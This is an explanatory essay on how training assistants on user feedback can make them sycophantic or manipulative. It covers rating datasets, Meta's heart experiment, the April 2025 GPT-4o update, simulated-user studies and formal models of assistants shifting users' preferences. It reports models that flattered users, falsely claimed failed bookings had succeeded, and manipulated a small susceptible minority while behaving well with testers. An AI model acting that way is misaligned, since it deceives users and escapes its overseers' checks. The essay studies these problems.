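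When researchers ask, people say they want answers to be factual and helpful. PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, lets researchers compare such statements with ratings. Its participants said how much various qualities of an AI's answers mattered to them, then talked to several models. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 of these ratings, given by 1,396 people to answers from 21 models.

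They measured twelve features of each answer's text. Seven were proxies for qualities the survey had asked about, such as similarity between answer and prompt as a proxy for helpfulness. The other five, including length, formatting and refusal language, were not in the survey. The analysis compared answers to the same prompt from the same person, and controlled for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen.

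| Feature of the answer | Change in rating for an increase of one standard deviation | Did the survey ask about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 points | No |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 | Yes, as helpfulness |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | No |
| Coherence | +1.58 | Yes |
| Words of caution | +0.05 | Yes, as safety |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 | No |

Together, the five features that nobody had asked about explained slightly more of the variation in ratings than the seven used as proxies for what people said they wanted, but both sets explained little. Who wrote the answer and where it appeared accounted for 19.5% of the variation within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised this only to 25.6%. Even the effect of length is modest compared with the 52-point gap between the best and worst answers in a typical conversation.

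It would be easy to conclude that people claim to want facts and actually reward bulk. The measures are too crude to show that. The stand-in for factual content counts numbers and capitalised words, which a false answer can have in plenty, and it bore almost no relation to how factual people found an answer. Length did: people saw longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. With a median of only 57 words, many of the answers had room for something useful. In their written comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer and 7% for a shorter one. (The software that searched the comments missed most requests of both kinds, so the true shares are probably higher.)

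Longer answers did better even when people compared two answers from the same model later in a conversation, although the difference fell to 1.84 points. Better models writing more therefore can't be the only explanation. But unlike the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, this one didn't add padding to answers to test its effect. The two results are consistent if people like the extra content that longer answers usually contain but dislike padding.

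Participants who said they cared more than others about a quality favoured models that other participants had found strong in it, but they gave no reliable extra credit to answers that scored well on the stand-in measure for it. So a person who says she values factual answers may well mean it, but she has to judge whether an answer is factual from what she sees on the page, including its length and layout.

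### Where approval makes answers more expensive

If people rewarded answers that are cheap to compute, short ones would win. Most of the evidence points the other way. Chatbot Arena is a public site where visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, took 10,000 of its English conversations from the summer of 2024 and had an AI model mark which answer in each pair showed more of various traits. They then measured how far the votes and the traits coincided:

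$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the agreement between votes and the trait beyond chance, and relevance is the share of pairs in which the trait favours one answer. Their product ranges from −1 to 1. A trait that favours one answer in half the pairs and has a $\kappa$ of 0.3 scores 0.15.

Structured formatting scored 0.17, verbosity 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and confident statements 0.10. Concision scored −0.09, an evasive tone −0.07, and refusals and admissions of uncertainty −0.05 each. These associations are weak, and an AI model's ratings of correctness may partly reflect how confident an answer sounds. Still, the answers that take the fewest words tended to lose, and voters appear to reward correctness at least as much as confidence.

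Knowledge seems to make readers favor longer answers slightly less. In another dataset that Findeis and colleagues examined, verbosity scored 0.30 to 0.32 with expert annotators, 0.37 with non-experts and 0.38 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

Some comparisons show hardly any effect of length. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the winning answers averaged 956 characters and the losing ones 940, and politeness and sentiment had little influence on their own. Whether an answer was a refusal also made no difference, but *Preference learning in shades of gray* classified nearly three-quarters of all the answers as refusals, a much higher share than in everyday use.

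Where users favour longer answers, satisfying them costs the provider more. Long reasoning also costs more, though it may improve an answer without lengthening the text that the rater sees. Findeis and colleagues compared the public version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with an experimental version that competed on Chatbot Arena in 2025. The experimental version wrote more in almost every comparison, and in a more enthusiastic tone. A provider that wants to spend less on computing will often have to go against what its users rate highly. If people come to accept shorter or hastier answers, their approval of such answers in these comparisons can't explain the change.

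The premise is better supported for features that a model can add without finding anything out. People like a tidy layout, confident answers tend to get more approval, and people can prefer answers that agree with them when the truth is hard to judge. But readers also reward truth and relevance, and they reject padding and needless jargon when they can see a plainer version alongside.

On this evidence, the generic list would probably beat the 40 words of praise for the café. The critique has a decent chance against the list if it shows its arithmetic, since explained corrections did much better than bare ones. That depends on whether the rater can tell if the $6,000 figure is right. Someone who has never seen the street can't distinguish a rent the assistant looked up from one it made up, and making one up takes less work.

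## What training on user feedback does to the assistant

Han and colleagues at Meta trained three versions of one assistant that differed only in how much weight they gave to a prediction of users' heart reactions, and tested all three with the public. This is close to an ideal test of whether training on user feedback changes an assistant. The other evidence comes from a product update that changed several things at once, from simulated users, and from ratings of past conversations.

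### What hearts rewarded

To train the predictor, the team collected a million replies from the Meta AI chatbot, each with up to ten earlier turns of the conversation and a label for whether the user had left a heart. Hearts are so rare that a model could be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting one, so the team over-sampled them until they made up a tenth of the data. Many hearts came from chats about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often left one as they said goodbye. They seldom left one on a refusal, even when refusing was right, so the predictor sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores. Filtering out such cases hardly helped, and the team relied on a separate safety score to counteract the problem.

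Across ten other versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts, the average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. A developer can use such a score to screen versions for popularity before any user sees them.

In the experiment, all three versions gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. Only the weight on hearts varied.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
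|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts | About 1,000 | About 1,097 | About 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Change in average length | – | +1% | −2% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise at the higher weight is statistically solid, though it is only 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The rise at the lower weight is less certain, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. The team calculated that interval as if every prompt were independent, but one user may send many, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

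The fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret because the score comes from a Bradley–Terry model trained on annotators' comparisons. Only differences between such scores are meaningful, so a 16% drop doesn't show how much worse an answer is. Han and colleagues don't think hearts and helpfulness are opposed, because answers that scored well on one tended to score well on the other. They attribute the loss to a fixed training budget, in which pushing towards hearts leaves less room to improve anything else.

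Tone changed most visibly. A sentiment classifier rated the heart-trained answers as more positive, and the researchers noticed more cheer and more exclamation marks. The original version told a grateful user to have a wonderful day, while a reply with a high heart score wished them a day full of joy, love and positivity. Length barely changed because the team had made sure that the heart score did not depend much on it. People often rate longer answers more highly, so this result shows that developers can keep a feature from growing if they watch for it.

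The farewells were an unintended result of training on hearts. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, presumably because people leave hearts at the end of pleasant conversations. The assistant learned to say goodbye even when there had been no pleasant conversation. At the higher weight, it sometimes said goodbye on every turn, mostly when the user's message was unclear. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many closing questions, such as "How can I help you further?"

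Training an assistant on users' approval can produce a different assistant from training it on how much people use it. An assistant that keeps ending conversations doesn't suit a company that wants people to use it more. Users who left more hearts on their first day were more likely to return, but that correlation doesn't mean that training an assistant to collect hearts will bring people back.

Warmth fits the premise that training supplies more of what is easy to provide, since a model can add it without finding anything out. The extra hearts came mostly from role-playing, relationship support and casual company, where warmth may also be part of what people wanted. The experiment measured tone but not whether the assistant agreed with users' mistakes or overpraised their plans, and a cheerful assistant can still point out a problem, such as rent that is too high.

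### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the assistant sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* article, that when one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

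The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the increase.

OpenAI did not publish the weights, but invented numbers show how changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.6 higher. If the two signals have weights $w_p$ and $w_t$, the honest answer leads by

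$$0.4\,w_p - 0.6\,w_t.$$

When the primary signal has a weight of 0.65 and the thumbs signal 0.35, the honest answer scores 0.05 higher than the flattering one. If the developer instead adds a signal for fresh information, which rates the two answers equally, and gives it a weight of 0.15, the primary signal keeps 0.85 and the honest answer scores 0.34 higher. If the developer adds both signals at these weights, the primary signal keeps only 0.50 and the honest answer scores 0.01 lower. Training then favours flattery, although neither addition would have caused this alone.

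The checks before release missed the problem because none of them measured sycophancy. The model did well on the standard evaluations, and users in the A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the users' approval and launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how the company chose this version. The *Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, four of whom said that the version, known internally as HH, stood out from a handful of candidates. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too prone to prolong conversations and validate the user. User feedback could therefore affect the product twice, first as a reward in training and then in the choice among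 finished versions.

Complaints began immediately. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included the restored version, so it was a poor baseline.

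The episode is weaker evidence about training than Meta's experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report a comparison of otherwise identical models with and without the thumbs signal. However, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's own teams concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

Users in the test liked a model that users at large then ridiculed, perhaps because compliments that please someone in one answer grate by the fiftieth. A test that counts ratings of single answers would miss this. The people who complained may also have been unusual. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, so a tiny fraction of them could produce a great many complaints. In that first statement, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account that followed,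 it promised to test for sycophancy before each release and said that personality problems would now be grounds for blocking one.

Recognizing that users reward flattery did not remove the commercial pressure to supply it. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, validated users less, and some of them found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

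### Simulated users and a susceptible minority

An assistant can please most users honestly and a few in harmful ways, and an average rating won't distinguish the two. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this possibility with simulated users, which were other language models that rated the replies. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model even then, with a method that learns from a thumbs up or down on individual answers and doesn't need pairs of answers to compare. After each round, the new version talked to the simulated users, and their ratings were used to train it in the next round.

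The researchers set up situations in which users would approve of some bad replies. In most of them, the model started out almost entirely harmless. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging users' harmful wishes, agreeing with extreme political opinions and claiming to have made bookings that had failed. The simulated customer rated the lie about the booking above an honest report because it couldn't see that the booking had failed, not because it was gullible.

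In one setting, Williams and colleagues made only some of the users susceptible. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and behave badly with them, while it treated everyone else properly. A tester can easily miss this behaviour. In a random sample of 100 conversations, the chance that none involves a susceptible user is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%, and a sample with two such conversations still looks 98% harmless. The harmful models also often did no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

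They also tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another AI model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

These older simulations are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Language models generated the users' reactions, and the researchers concede that these don't represent real feedback in every setting. The researchers also gave the model descriptions implying that a user was dependent or easily convinced, and real users seldom describe themselves that way. Still, the problem could arise even if only a small minority of users approve of harmful answers, as long as the model has some clue to who they are. A long conversation about a user's troubles could provide one.

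### How real users rated risky conversations

Anthropic has looked for harmful influence in real conversations with its assistant, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. For example, if she is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, an assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't express what she thinks.

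A transcript seldom shows a person's values, so the team measured disempowerment *potential*. It counted conversations in which the assistant could have distorted the user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or decisions that depend on the user's own values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

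The team applied this procedure to 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe category was potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. When beliefs were at risk, it was usually because the assistant sycophantically validated something the user already believed, and rarely because it invented something outright. Users typically asked for the validation, got it, and built on it.

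Sharma, McCain and colleagues checked whether users liked such conversations by analysing a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumb up or down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, and this held across subjects. People who appeared to have adopted a false belief also gave more thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's words, or accepted its moral judgement, in a way that conflicted with their own values, and these users often said they regretted it. People don't regret a false belief while they still hold it, so thumb ratings fail to flag the problem in the case where they would be most useful.

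These ratings don't establish that people prefer disempowering answers. Two of the three categories depend largely on what the user does, such as regularly asking the assistant to make decisions for them. People who trust an assistant that much probably like it already and would give it more thumbs-up whatever it said. The ratings also cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The category for distorted beliefs is better evidence because it depends on what the assistant says. Still, a person who asks for reassurance may be easier to please than one who asks for working code.

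The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply from about June. The rise could mean that assistants and their users were pushing each other towards more deference. It could also mean that people had become more willing to confide in an assistant, or that users who once clicked thumbs-down on failed code had less to complain about and dropped out of the sample. The team does not attribute the rise to any one cause.

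### Why a preference model was less indulgent than users

If users give such conversations a thumbs-up more often, a preference model used in training might score them higher too. Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested one of these models with best-of-N sampling. They generated 3,600 conversations in which a user invites a disempowering reply, for example by asking what to do or asking the assistant to confirm a claim, and kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 marked the disempowering ones.

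The team compared the real preference model with two imaginary ones, of which one always picks a disempowering answer if there is one and the other always avoids it. If a share $p$ of the answers to a prompt are disempowering, these two end up with a disempowering answer at rates of

$$1-(1-p)^N \quad\text{and}\quad p^N.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and eight answers to choose from, the rate of disempowering answers would be about 94% if the preference model always scored them above the others, and less than 0.01% if it always scored them below. If its scores were unrelated to disempowerment, the rate would stay at 30%. The real model behaved much like this last case. As the team selected more strongly for high-scoring answers, the rate had more room to move, but it neither rose nor fell substantially.

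Part of the difference from the thumbs data is that a thumb records one person's reaction to her own conversation, whereas Anthropic trained the preference model to favour answers that are honest and harmless as well as helpful. An answer that pleases a user by confirming a delusion should therefore lose on both honesty and harmlessness. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o fits this pattern, since the primary reward restrained sycophancy until user ratings diluted it. Neither case suggests that the restraint is strong, and the preference model in the 2023 study of sycophancy was also a weak check.

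The thumbs data also compare different people in different conversations, while best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt. If trusting users give a thumbs-up more readily, the thumbs data will show approval of disempowerment even when nobody would choose the disempowering answer over a better one. Best-of-N excludes this explanation because the prompt is the same for every answer it compares.

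But the second test may understate the problem. Its prompts were artificial, and the model that marked the answers sometimes gave different marks to answers with no apparent difference between them. These random errors make any preference the real model has look weaker, but they don't affect the two imaginary models, which select answers using the same marks that are later used to count them. The real model may therefore be less neutral than it looks beside them.

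### Sycophancy in models since GPT-4o

Developers now look for sycophancy before release. In 2025, Anthropic listed it as a subject of its alignment assessment for Claude Opus 4.5. *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an assessment of developers' claims published on a personal website, repeats Anthropic's report that its 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1. The importance of that relative drop depends on how sycophantic the older model was. If it was sycophantic in 20% of test conversations, for example, the newer models would be sycophantic in 3–6%.

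Results for OpenAI's models conflict. On *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a listing on the benchmark-collecting site Wizwand, GPT-4o scores 14.5 and the two GPT-5 models score 5.2 and 4, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. But on Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100*, from April 2026, GPT-5.2 has a higher sycophancy rate (53) than GPT-4o (34). SYCON-Bench tests how models respond when a user disputes what they have said, and a model might stop flattering people but still give in just as easily when challenged. Both listings are second-hand, so they deserve only modest weight.

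Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) ran an independent test with a clearer method in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They rewrote ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum as requests for advice and gave them to five models. In each conflict, the forum's readers had decided that the person posting was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user had done anything wrong. When the models had no information about the user, the rate of sycophantic answers was 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 36% for Claude Sonnet 4, 41% for GPT 5.1, 61% for Llama 4 Scout and 73% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT-4o graded the answers and agreed with the majority of three human judges in 81.5% of a sample.

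None of these comparisons includes the leading models of the second half of 2026, so the current rate of sycophancy is uncertain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports "no new concerning alignment properties", a phrase that covers much more than sycophancy and includes no rate for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. This is especially relevant to sycophancy, which varies with what the assistant knows about the user.

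### What happens when the assistant knows the user

Most tests of sycophancy give the model no history with the user, but many assistants now remember past conversations. In its fuller account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

To test this directly, Jain and colleagues had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then repeated the ten requests for advice, giving the models either a student's full conversation history or a short profile drawn from it.

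| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the full history it was drawn from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. Some models also became more agreeable after long conversations that had nothing to do with the user. Llama 4 Scout's rate of sycophantic answers rose by 15 points after these conversations. The sycophancy of GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, stayed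 steady with both the history and the profile, so memory doesn't have to increase sycophancy.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, distinguish warmth from agreement. They gave nine models invented descriptions of users, including details such as age, education and personality, and had another model compare the answers with those written without a description. Personalised answers generally offered more emotional validation and hedged more. When giving advice, however, the models were less likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, and sometimes used the description of the user's personality to question it. In debates, where they acted more like peers, they became more open to the user's position. In a longer debate test of only one model, the model abandoned its position more often when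 its opponent argued from personal experience.

Kelley and Riedl also used posts from the Reddit forum, and on these posts personalisation did not change how the models assigned blame. This seems to contradict the large increases that Jain and colleagues found with memory profiles. However, the two studies used different models and different instructions. Kelley and Riedl supplied a description and let the model decide what to do with it, whereas Jain and colleagues told the model to personalise. A model may interpret "personalise" as "take the user's side". If so, a developer could reduce the problem by rewording the instruction.

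An assistant's memory of a user changes its answers without any further training. If a user finds her assistant more agreeable in December than in January, she may be talking to the same model, now with a year of notes about her. Researchers studying feedback-based training would have to hold those notes fixed, or they could mistake the effects of memory for effects of training.

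## How training could reward an assistant for changing its users

An assistant trained to earn users' approval may also change what they approve of, though feedback-based training usually treats their standards as fixed. A user who gives quick answers low marks may later give them higher marks because the answers have improved or because he has come to expect less.

Training on user feedback could change what users want through steering or through drift. In steering, training rewards the assistant for making users easier to please, just as it would reward any other strategy that increases later reward. In drift, training doesn't reward the assistant for changing users. Users get used to the answers they receive, their ratings change accordingly, and the next version learns from those ratings.

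### From clicks to changed users

The argument about steering began with recommender systems. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell discusses the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which are typically designed to maximise clicks. He argues that an algorithm can get more clicks by showing people what they already like, or by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict. He thinks people with extreme political views are more predictable, and that an algorithm that learns from clicks will therefore push users towards extremes even though nobody programmed it to.

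Russell claims that this was already happening, which is harder to defend than the claim that it could happen. An algorithm gains a lot by matching people's existing tastes, and any gain from changing those tastes may be too small and slow to distinguish from noise in the data. Clicks can also become more predictable without any change in what people want. Someone who discovers a cookery channel will reliably click on its later videos, but he may only have learned that the channel exists.

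Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) made the worry testable in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. An auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it later receives. Such a shift isn't always bad, since a collision alarm can prevent some of the crashes it predicts. A recommender can cause one by changing what its users click on, or by driving away the users whose clicks it predicts badly. Krueger and colleagues add that the same problem can arise whenever human feedback enters training, because one way to improve the score is to make people's preferences easier to satisfy.

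"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" defines an incentive as present if a behaviour would raise the score, and as revealed if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and training. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. For example, a recommender that gets no data on how today's recommendation affects tomorrow's users may behave as if changing them would not raise its score.

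The researchers built a small game to find out what reveals a hidden incentive. On each turn, a greedy move earns half a point more than a patient move but loses a whole point on the next turn. Always being greedy averages −½ a turn, and always being patient averages 0. The researchers set the learner to maximise only its current reward, so it should have chosen the greedy move, and ordinary learners almost always did. Patience seems good in this game, but a recommender with the same tendency could give up clicks now to make its users easier to predict later.

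The behaviour changed when the team trained many learners at once and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each learner's reward still covered only the current turn, but large populations often learned the patient move, even when the team replaced learners after every turn. The likely explanation is that a learner that is patient now was probably patient on the previous turn too, so its score benefits from the situation its earlier behaviour created.

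A/B testing of assistants has a similar structure. If a developer keeps one group of users on version A and another on version B for two weeks, the second week's feedback comes from people who have already used their version for a week. A version that has lowered its users' expectations may therefore look better. Nobody has shown that this affects real A/B tests of assistants, but basing each answer's reward only on the user's immediate reaction doesn't rule it out.

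Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the advantage by rotating the learners, so that each inherited a situation another had created. This mostly worked in the game but worked poorly in a toy model of news recommendation. In that model, seeing an article on a topic always increased a simulated reader's interest in it, and readers used the service more if they liked its top article. Selection among recommenders made predictions accurate sooner and made readers' interests change faster and further. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of reader was left. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't exploit the opportunity.

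The researchers built a model in which readers could be changed, so the result is not evidence of how changeable real readers are. The same limit applies to *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), in which a standard learning algorithm learned a policy that shifted simulated users' tastes in media. Both studies show that common training methods can teach a system to find and exploit ways of influencing users where they exist.

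### Whose judgement counts

If a person changes while an assistant is serving him, it becomes unclear which of his judgements the assistant should satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, made this ambiguity explicit by extending the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a learner that acts step by step. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, consists of

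$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle.$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of situations the assistant can be in, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions it can take, and $\Theta$ is the set of states the person can be in. The rule $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of each next situation and each next state of the person after an action. $R_\theta$ is the reward that a person in state $\theta$ would give to what happened. The reward therefore depends on the state of the person judging as well as on the situation, the action and the result, whereas the standard process has a single reward function that depends only on the last three.

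A person's state includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so it can change without a preference shift as defined earlier, for example when the person learns something. Carroll and colleagues count a change as the assistant's influence if it differs from how the person would have changed had the assistant done nothing. That difference is clear in a mathematical model, but it's hard to establish for someone who has used an assistant every day for a year.

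The real-time objective adds up the rewards that the person gives at each of $H$ steps, as he is at that step:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

According to Carroll and colleagues, recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise total clicks implicitly pursue this objective, because each click comes from the user as he is at the time. The initial-reward objective instead judges every step by his starting state, $\theta_0$:

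$$U_{\text{IR}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

A developer may attempt something like this by learning a user's preferences once, then training an assistant on long simulated conversations and using those fixed preferences to score them.

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one earns −100 but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who then rates each one +100. Over three steps, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Under the real-time objective, the best policy for any horizon longer than two steps is to convert Bob and keep showing him conspiracy theories.

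The initial-reward objective protects Bob only if the developer learned his preferences before he changed. Otherwise, the best policy under this objective is to keep him a conspiracy theorist, and to convert him again if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Training entrenches whatever the person wanted when the developer learned his preferences, even if he would later have had good reason to change his mind. Relearning his preferences every few months may not help, since the converted Bob will say he wants to stay as he is.

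An assistant trained on a person's original preferences can also gain reward by changing him. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that maximises reward as measured by his original preferences encourages him to write, which changes him into someone who hates writing, and then keeps encouraging him.

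### A man who comes to accept quick answers

Suppose a man regularly asks an assistant factual questions, and the assistant can either check an answer or reply at once. Checks succeed 60% of the time. A successful check is worth 10 to him and a failed one is worth nothing, so a checked answer is worth 6 on average. A quick answer is worth 4 until he has had one. His standard then changes, and every later quick answer is worth 9. Checked answers are still worth 6 on average.

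Over $H$ turns, the totals under the real-time objective are

$$\text{checked: } 6H, \qquad \text{quick: } 4 + 9(H-1) = 9H - 5.$$

| Turns counted | Checked answers | Quick answers, judged by his standard at the time | Quick answers, judged by his original standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 13 | 8 |
| 3 | 18 | 22 | 12 |
| 10 | 60 | 85 | 40 |

Training that counts one turn favours checking, and training that counts two or more favours quick answers. Quick answers leave the user two points worse off on every turn by his original standard, but each of his ratings after the first is higher than the average rating for checked answers. If the developer judged every turn by the user's original standard, checking would score higher however many turns training counted. If the developer learned his standard after the first quick answer and judged every turn by that, quick answers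 would score 9 and checked answers 6 on every turn, as in Bob's lock-in.

If later quick answers are worth $v$ instead of 9, with $v$ above 6, steering pays once

$$H > \frac{v-4}{v-6}.$$

For $v = 9$, the threshold is 5/3, so two turns are enough. For $v = 6.5$, the threshold is 5, so training has to count at least six turns. If $v$ is 6 or less, no number of turns is enough. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this for a person who can change only once and irreversibly. If the assistant's average long-run reward after the change is higher than the best it could get without the change, then causing the change scores higher under the real-time objective when the horizon is long enough.

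The theorem leaves open which way people change. Suppose a well-explained check taught the man to appreciate checks, so that later successful ones were worth 15 to him. Checked answers would then earn 6 on the first turn and 9 on average after that, or $9H - 3$ in total. This is more than quick answers earn at every length, so training would reward the assistant for making him more demanding. Steering therefore leads to quicker answers only if people can more easily learn to be satisfied by quick answers than to value careful ones, which is an empirical question.

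The man's ratings could also be high without his preferences having changed. Suppose he becomes more generous and adds five points to every answer's rating, quick or checked. He still ranks answers as before, but training on single ratings rewards whatever made him generous. Training on comparisons between two answers to the same question does not reward it, because the five points cancel out.

### When quick answers also cost less

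In this example, training favored quick answers because the man came to rate them highly, and it would have done so even if they had cost as much to produce as checked ones. A company with no interest in saving money could therefore train an assistant that lowers its users' standards.

Now suppose a checked answer costs the provider $k$ points more than a quick one, and the developer subtracts the extra cost from the score. Checked answers earn $(6-k)H$, while quick answers still earn $9H-5$. If $k$ is greater than 2, quick answers score higher even on the first turn. Training would then favour giving the man worse answers because they are cheaper, even if his standard never changed.

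A smaller cost difference makes it worthwhile to cause smaller changes in him. Suppose he comes to value later quick answers at only 5 instead of 4. When cost doesn't count, causing this change is never worthwhile, because he values a checked answer at 6. If checking adds 1.5 points of cost, checked answers earn $4.5H$ over $H$ turns and quick ones earn $5H-1$. The totals are equal at two turns, and quick answers earn more from the third turn on.

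This suggests a way to tell the two pressures apart. If cost alone explains a move towards quick answers, the move should happen even when training counts only one turn and users' standards stay fixed. A move caused by steering should depend on later turns and on whether users' standards change. A provider that saves money by switching to a smaller model has not steered its users, even if they later get used to the result.

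### Training that scores one answer at a time

A natural objection is that much assistant training can't reward this kind of plan. In the standard set-up, each answer is scored on its own, so the man's quick answer earns 4 and the checked one earns 6. Any later gain from his lower standard would come on a different prompt, so the algorithm wouldn't credit it to the first quick answer. Paid raters make such a reward even less likely, because changing the user doesn't change the rater.

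If training does work that way, the objection holds for the plan in the worked example. It is unclear how much of current assistants' training counts reward over whole conversations. But scoring each answer separately still leaves some reward for influencing users.

One reason is that the person rates the answer after reading it. Carroll and colleagues note that the standard way of training language models on human comparisons resembles their "final-reward" objective, in which the person judges everything from the state he ends up in. That objective rewards converting Bob even with a one-step horizon, since Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he gives the rating. In the worked example, suppose the quick answer adds that nobody could check this in a reasonable time, and the man believes it. If this changes his standard before he rates the answer, the quick answer gets a 9 immediately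 and scores higher than the checked answer without any later turns. The only change may be that he now has a false belief. Similarly, in Sharma and colleagues' study of misconceptions, a persuasive false explanation sometimes scored higher than a true correction.

Training with a short horizon also misses harm that appears later. Suppose an answer that promises more than it delivers earns a reward of 8 the first time and 3 on every later turn, because the user stops trusting the assistant, while honest answers earn 6 every turn. Overpromising earns more over one turn (8 against 6) but less over two (11 against 12). Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as their example of this pattern, and report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it.

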